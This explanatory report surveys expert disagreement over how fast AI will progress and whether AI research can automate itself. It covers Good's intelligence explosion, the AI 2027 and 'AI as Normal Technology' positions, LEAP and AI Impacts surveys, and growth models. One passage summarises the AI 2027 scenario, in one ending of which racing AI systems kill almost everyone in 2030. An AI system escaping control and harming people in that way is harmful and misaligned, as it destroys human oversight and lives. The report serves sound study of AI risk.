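# Expert disagreement over rapid AI progress, and how to weigh a scenario that is plausible but unconfirmed

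## What is being disagreed about

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree sharply about how fast it will improve over the next few years, and about whether AI systems will do much of the improving themselves. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research soon, leading to machines far beyond human ability. Others expect bottlenecks in research, business and public institutions to keep AI progress, or at least its effects, gradual over decades.

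AI research is mostly trial and error, as the blog Second Thoughts explains in *When Decades Become Days*. Researchers have plenty of ideas for training a better model, but nobody can judge in advance which will work. To test an idea, a team writes the code, trains a model with it and checks whether the model improved. Each experiment uses expensive computing power, so companies prize the few people with a good sense of which experiments to run. Much of the dispute is about what would happen if AI did most or all of these steps.

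### Credence

Nobody can look up the answer, so people compare their credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true).

Two people can accept the same facts and hold different credences. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Suppose two readers, Maria and Tom, both believe the figure. Maria thinks writing code was the slow part of AI research, so she expects the extra code to speed up progress. Her credence that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2029 is 0.6. Tom thinks researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish and working out what to try next. He expects extra code to help little with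 either, so his credence is 0.1.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Maria and Tom disagree about what the eightfold rise is evidence of, so an audit confirming the figure would not settle their disagreement. Tom also accepts that Maria could be right. If he is well calibrated, about one in ten of the claims to which he gives a credence of 0.1 will come true.

### From Good's machine to automated research

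The idea that machines might speed up their own improvement is about sixty years old. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which references date to either 1965 or 1966. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, which appears in the fuller text in a book extract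 on Bookmate.

Good's argument assumes a machine that already beats everyone at everything, and it assumes that building "better machines" would lead to an explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, even a cleverer designer may take longer to find it, and progress could slow down. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed predictions. His argument does not depend on that forecast, which was wrong.

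In today's version, the machine only has to be good at AI research at the start, rather than better than everyone at everything. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. It ranges from an assistant that fixes errors in a researcher's code to a system that plans, builds and trains its own successor without help. Favaro and Clark reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last case, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI improving AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) decline to say exactly how fast progress would have to be, and call any such threshold fairly arbitrary.

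According to Davidson and colleagues, AI could improve AI software, meaning the training methods, the data and the techniques for getting more out of a finished model. It could also improve the design of computer chips and, with capable robots, build more chip factories. They expect software to come first because the work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data needed to automate it and have direct access to their own ways of working. Software improvements also involve shorter delays. Training a leading model takes about three months, whereas a better chip takes many months to reach data centres in large numbers and a new factory takes years. An intelligence explosion of the modern kind could therefore begin inside a few companies, using existing chips and factories.

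### Two texts from April 2025

Two publications from April 2025 have come to represent opposite ends of the debate. One of them, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario, a description of one particular course of events. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. Their central prediction is that superhuman AI will change the world over the following decade by more than the Industrial Revolution did. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and each model helps to build the next. During 2027, its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks. The story has two endings. In one, the race between companies and countries continues, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the developers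 slow down, and things go better.

Readers often take the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will transform the economy and society slowly, over decades, and that people can and should keep it under control as a tool. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They divide progress into inventing AI methods, making useful products, and the long process of getting people and organisations to use them, and they argue that each stage can only go so fast. Their main precedent is electric power.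 For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor offer slow transformation as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

Their thesis has also been misread as a claim that AI is about to stall. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* corrected this later in 2025. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. This makes their position less vulnerable to new advances than a prediction that AI will stall, but also harder to test, because the test results that companies publish with each new model bear on only part of it.

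### Four questions inside one

These texts address at least four slightly different questions, so a reader cannot simply ask which text is right.

One disagreement is over when AI will match or exceed skilled humans at most cognitive work, a point usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, and a forecast means little without one. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a definition on which a single system can perform all economically valuable tasks. They object that automation itself changes which tasks are valuable, so the standard keeps changing. They also cite a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, which is far short of doing a scientist's job. *Common Ground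 between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a later joint statement by the two author teams, uses a much more demanding idea, "strong AGI". It describes this as AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply.

Whether AI research will be automated is a separate question from whether AI will reach AGI. Automated research could arrive first, since a system might run an AI laboratory's experiments very well and still be a poor lawyer. AGI could also come first. Second Thoughts points out that software engineers spend much of their time on work other than writing code, and that large projects call for judgement, such as noticing that an approach is not working. If AI can acquire that judgement only by becoming broadly capable, full automation of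 research will have to wait for something close to AGI.

Experts also disagree about whether automating AI research would speed progress sharply. Progress in AI depends on computing power and data as well as talent. If AI made researchers five times as productive while the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would speed up by much less than five times, and experts dispute how much less. Even people who take the intelligence explosion seriously are unsure. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%.

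The last disagreement is over how soon the economy and society would change. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns effects, even a very capable system does not meet it while it remains in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey to illustrate the difference between having a technology and relying on it. In the survey, 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

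Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next. A chip engineer could expect AI to do all AI research by 2029 and still expect no explosion, because the wait for computing power would be as long as before. A hospital administrator could expect the explosion and still doubt that her hospital would work very differently five years later. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a mixed position. They allow that AI might one day improve its own methods without limit, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They think even unlimited improvement in methods would not produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, because the main obstacles lie outside the systems, such as the need to test new medicines on patients. Over the long run, though, they expect AI to automate most of today's cognitive tasks. The answers are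 much more closely linked in *AI 2027*, where automated research produces the acceleration, the acceleration produces superhuman AI, and superhuman AI remakes the economy within a few years.

The two camps disagree about which question matters most. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, considers recursive self-improvement a crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it was not a crux for them because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence.

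The joint statement of November 2025 clarified the disagreement. In it, both teams agree that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. They disagree about how it could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build it in a laboratory alone, because it would need long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of development. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see current systems as forerunners of strong AGI and think it will more likely than not arrive within the decade.

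### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that AI developers use AI heavily in their own research, and that capabilities have risen quickly on most measures. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that AI development "already relies heavily on AI", and the reliance has since grown. Anthropic claimed that by May 2026 Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a sceptical essay by Salvaggio (2026), repeats the figure. Favaro and Clark report that in March 2024 the best Claude model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later a newer one could complete 12-hour tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the most recent outside check on 5 November 2026, after spending 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data. As The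 Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Its central figure was 1.9 times, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still direct the work. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In their joint statement, both author teams predicted that AI would soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. They also agreed that such scores overstate how useful a system is in practice, but disagreed about how much.

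## How far apart the estimates are

Several research groups have surveyed experts about AI progress, and the answers vary widely. In a small poll of AI researchers in October 2026, about a fifth said that AGI already exists. In a much larger survey published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every human occupation by 2098. Some of this gap is real disagreement about where AI is heading, but a good deal of it comes from how the questions were worded and how their terms were defined.

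### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The institute chose prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the results describe those people and not AI experts in general. The panel consists of 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

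Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists estimated how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. They also said in which year they would expect this, if it happened at all. AGI here meant a commercially available system that met two conditions:

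- It could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it would cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

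The panel's dates, including the median of 2050, apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. Someone who gave exactly these answers would put the chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The chance would be 20% for 2039 and 60% for 2065, and it would pass 50% only around 2057. This is only a rough guide, because the institute took the median of each answer separately and perhaps no panelist holds this exact set of views. Even so, this fairly slow forecast implies a one-in-five chance of AGI, under a very demanding definition, within about thirteen years.

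The leaders of the top AI companies expect much faster progress. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and report that most of the panel rejects timelines that short.

Panelists also disagree a lot with one another. In 2025, the institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter said less than 30%. Forecasts about medicine varied similarly. A quarter of the experts thought that drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter thought they would bring in less than 10%.

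Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in forecasts comes from experts disagreeing with each other, and how much from each expert being unsure. As an invented example, suppose half of a panel thinks AI will assist with about 20% of working hours in 2030, the other half thinks about 40%, and each person's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 points. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Each half's forecast is 10 points from the panel's average of 30%, so disagreement contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. Individual uncertainty contributes another 10² = 100, so each source accounts for half of the total.

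The real panel's results were almost the same. Across all the questions on which people could express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Even if the experts settled all their differences, a wide range of outcomes would remain possible. In the invented example, the overall standard deviation would fall only from about 14 points to 10.

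Opinions have moved only a little since 2025. In both the first wave and the spring 2026 wave, nine months later, the institute asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which brought the two groups closer together. About three-quarters of participants ended within one level of where they had started, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The question was about impact, not dates, so the answers don't show whether the same people now expect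 AGI sooner.

Superforecasters were slightly more cautious than experts in 2025, but that no longer holds on every question. In the spring 2026 wave, panelists forecast when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### LEAP's "rapid progress" figure

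One LEAP result warrants particular caution. When Murphy and colleagues first released their report, in November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant but falls well short of this.

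The 23% was a forecast of how the panel would vote, which can be far from the probability a person would give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique on an online forum, reproduces the wording of the question. The institute asked the panel "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030.

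For example, suppose a panelist called Priya has a credence of 0.1 in rapid progress. She expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 15% to choose it if progress is not. She should predict that, on average, 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Her colleague Daniel has a credence of 0.3, but he expects 65% to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 5% if it is not. His prediction is 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 5%, which is also 23%.

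Nobody can infer the panel's actual credences from these answers. Some panelists may also have misread the question, and at least one superforecaster later said that he had.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It asked about panelists' votes because it can count them and score the forecasts, even if people are still arguing in 2030 about which scenario came true. That is a good reason to include the question, but the institute could also have asked each person directly for their own probability. Most of the report's other findings do not depend on this question.

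Panelists choose the best match out of three scenarios, so "rapid" could win even if half of its details never happened. The critique also objects that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. In late 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, although that question sets a stricter standard.

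A later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring the missing probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it asked 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to divide 100% between similar slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These figures are all below 23%, but the difference may come from surveying different people rather than from the new wording. Respondents also had to judge which scenario an expert panel would consider the best match, so their answers are still a slightly indirect measure of their own beliefs about AI.

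Karger and colleagues also examined why experts' economic forecasts differ. Each respondent forecast economic growth overall, then under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. The forecasts spread out when everyone assumed the rapid scenario, whereas they should have converged if experts differed mainly about how fast AI will improve. The overall medians for annual US growth in the late 2040s lay between 2.5% and 3.0%. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 3.5% and the median AI professional 5.3%. Over twenty years, the economy would double at the economists' rate and nearly triple at the AI professionals' rate. Karger and colleagues concluded that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they differ on how soon it will exist. The economic effect of such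 AI is the last of the four questions in the previous section, and it seems to be the one that divides economic forecasters most.

### Inside and outside the leading laboratories

LEAP covers AI broadly, but a smaller study dealt directly with automated AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a leading AI company, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people.

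Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs the whole research cycle. But sixteen also gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Many of these researchers seem to have taken the risk seriously without thinking it likely.

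Researchers disagreed about how clear the path to automated research was, and their views often varied with where they worked. Those at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

Participants offered competing explanations for the split. People inside the companies said they had watched systems improve year after year while the arguments for an imminent slowdown kept failing. They also said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, whereas one academic said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some people at the companies acknowledged that strong believers in fast progress tend to leave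 universities to work there. If so, part of the split existed before anyone saw inside information, and not all of it is evidence that insiders know more.

The split is also hard to reconcile with LEAP. In the panel's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists made broadly similar forecasts. The institute compared these groups in pairs on many questions and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. One possible explanation is that LEAP's industry group consists mostly of people outside the five leading companies, so its forecasts are weak evidence of what laboratory insiders think. Another is that the interviews were not representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but 157 did not take part. They found ten of their participants through personal networks and recommendations.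 They used an AI system to sort participants' views into categories, and did not ask everyone for numerical probabilities. The study is good evidence of how people at the laboratories reason and why academics resist the idea, but poor evidence of how many people hold each view.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the latest round that it covers, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, but researchers answered the questions in December 2024. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the final sample was 1,580. Researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented, since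 those companies now publish less in these venues.

AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098.

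The two dates are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as examining patients, planning operations and carrying them out, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do the surgeon's job too. Combining the tasks and taking responsibility for the result also sound like tasks, and they would have to be extraordinarily difficult to take another 56 years. According to Portfolio, the survey team said it was unclear why the gap was so large, but thought differences in definitions and wording might be part of the reason.

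AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports their forecasts for automation as 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 round, the gap was even larger, at more than a century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, uses the 2023 gap to illustrate how strongly wording affects expert surveys. It also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

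AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, found that news reports and commentators had quoted the result for tasks, which gave the earlier date, far more often than the result for occupations. The reanalysis combined the two and estimated a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also changed the statistical methods, so 2073 is not simply a midpoint between the two original results. Combining the questions is debatable, because if one of them confused people, their mistaken answers would also affect the combined estimate.

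People who quote 2042 and people who quote 2098 are citing answers to different questions in the same survey. Changing the question moved the answer about eleven times as far as it moved between the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The trend still has some value, because the question about tasks stayed the same and the date came closer each time. But the date itself is much less reliable than the direction of the trend.

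### What counts as AGI

The October 2026 poll shows how much estimates depend on the definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two-thirds thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, whereas the median LEAP expert puts the chance by 2039 at only about one in five.

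The Cybernews poll was small, and its respondents may not be typical. But the two results also differ because the questions set different standards. A system that writes good code, drafts contracts and solves physics problems might meet the Cybernews standard of "a wide range" of tasks. LEAP requires the system to beat all but the top tenth of professionals in every non-physical occupation, at a limited price. One person could say without contradiction that AGI exists by the Cybernews standard and will not exist by the LEAP standard until 2050.

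Self-improvement raises a similar problem. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% said recursive self-improvement already existed. The poll described it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. A researcher who sees AI writing most of a company's code might think this is close enough to count. Favaro and Clark's stricter definition, which requires a system to build its successor without help, would exclude this case.

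Definitions explain much less of the gap between LEAP and the forecasts from the *AI 2027* team. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead updated their estimates for two milestones:

- An "automated coder" is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- "Top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

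Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The *AI 2027* team's computer model had produced about 70% and nearly 90%, which he considered too confident. Kokotajlo expects an automated coder sooner. The team estimated that events had moved about three-quarters as fast as in *AI 2027*, and at that rate an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was no later than early 2029. Lifland's median is later, and the gap between them has not shrunk as the dates have approached, which Lifland has called somewhat concerning.

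Kokotajlo's milestone is at least as demanding as LEAP's in most respects, since it requires AI to match the best experts, not just professionals at the 90th percentile. If definitions were the main cause of the gap, his date should be later than the panel's, but it is about twenty years earlier. However, the team's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or anyone else slowing it down. LEAP panelists could take a slowdown into account, and anyone who thought one likely would give a later date for that reason alone.

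The table sets these thresholds side by side.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What AI must be able to do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playtech | 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists; 66% in total expect it within five years |
| Kokotajlo | One forecaster, summer 2026 | Virtually all cognitive tasks, as well as top experts, assuming no slowdown | Median no later than early 2029 |
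| Portfolio | 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work, better than a 90th-percentile professional, at limited cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Portfolio | The same survey, December 2024 | Every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

There is no reliable way to tell how much of the total spread comes from wording. The AI Impacts surveys show that wording can move an estimate by more than fifty years. But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question, as the LEAP experts did about the Millennium Prize Problems, and clearer definitions would not remove that disagreement.

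### Policymakers

The largest group on the LEAP panel is people who work on AI policy, at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The institute found no systematic difference between their forecasts and those of the other experts. Karger and colleagues recruited 25 policy professionals from US think tanks, research institutions and government-affiliated organisations, but in most analyses grouped them with 27 people from AI companies. A quarter of this combined group gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

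These are mostly people who advise policymakers, who may hold different views themselves. None of the surveys sampled legislators, ministers or senior officials as a group, so there are no comparable figures for what the people who would vote on or enforce AI laws believe about rapid progress. Figures for staff at the leading AI companies are also limited. LEAP included 20 people from five such companies in 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed seven current employees, and AI Impacts probably reached too few for a comparable figure.

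## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

People who expect AGI by 2029 and people who expect it around 2050 often disagree about what would happen once AI systems did most AI research. Extra researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress, but researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress accelerates if AI's ability to do research grows faster than the research gets harder, and slows down if that ability grows more slowly, even with AI doing all the work.

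### The growth model

Economists have a simple formula for this. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take it from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation and apply it to AI. In slightly different notation, it is:

growth rate of S ∝ E^λ × S^(−β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". S is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by the computing power a given result requires. If S doubles, the same result takes half as much computing power. E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

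Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E doubles too. Because E rises in step with S, the formula becomes:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller.

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. When the first takes six months, all ten take just under three years at 0.2 and ten years at −0.2. The tenth doubling takes less than two months at 0.2 and 21 months at −0.2.

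If λ − β stayed at 0.2 forever, S would become infinite after about 46 months. No real software can do that, so λ − β must fall eventually. The model is useful for working out whether progress would start to accelerate, but not how far the acceleration would go.

### When AI does only part of the research

The calculation above assumes that AI does everything. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when AI does only part of the work:

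speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI can take over, and s is how many times faster AI does that part.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. That part now takes 0.9 days and the other ten days are unchanged, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times faster. If AI can do 99 days' worth at that speed, the project takes about two days, or about 50 times faster.

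Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the first project more than ten times faster, because the remaining part would still take ten days. Once AI is very fast at some tasks, extra speed on them hardly helps, and progress depends on whether AI can take over the rest. However, the law assumes that the rest stays the same size. A team that can get code written with almost no effort might redesign its projects to need fewer of the slow steps.

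### Four pictures of automation

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants easily talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation would go, and it describes four of these pictures.

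In the explosion scenario, AI does more and more of the research. It might raise research productivity by 20% at first, then multiply it by 10, 100 and 1,000. Some tasks resist automation for a while, but AI improves so fast that it soon masters those too, and people end up with almost no part in the work. In the fizzle scenario, AI also takes over a growing share of the research, but each round of improvements contributes too little to the next, and capabilities level off fairly early. In the growth model, an explosion requires λ to exceed β; otherwise progress fizzles.

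In the Amdahl's law picture, AI never learns some parts of AI research. It might write the code and run the experiments while people still devise new research programmes and operate the data centres, so progress continues at a manageable pace. In the expanding pie picture, the job keeps growing, because each time AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to require a new kind of work that AI cannot do yet. A researcher who no longer writes code might instead design tests for skills that earlier models lacked. Progress could be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

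Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence can show which picture is right, partly because a fizzle can look like an explosion at first. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI can improve only some of the methods that go into a model. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process gets cheaper, the total cost falls quickly towards half its old level, then stops falling because the other process costs as much as ever. Some methods also have little room for improvement. If software already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

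### The case for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a software-only explosion. They asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. The computing power needed to train a leading model can afterwards run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated research workforce could therefore be much larger than the human one. They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that the new workforce could cut the doubling time to a month or two.

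The workforce might be less productive at first. Eth and Davidson note that an early system might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, although that thinking time would fall as the software improved.

Whether the doublings would keep getting shorter depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. In the growth model, r equals λ/β, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

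Eth and Davidson estimated r from the history of several kinds of software, mostly using studies by the research group Epoch AI. Their central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to allocate resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even that evidence is consistent with a fizzle. The studies leave out some ways in which AI has improved, including entirely new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4.

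They then lowered the estimate again, because the historical figures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, and some of the progress may have depended on that. For a fixed number of chips, their best guess for r is about 0.5 to 2. If λ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last when r is 0.5, and 71% as long when r is 2, so the range includes both a clear fizzle and a clear explosion. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody acts to prevent it, but say that nobody can be confident either way.

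They also point out that progress could be fast even if returns are diminishing and each doubling takes longer than the last. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

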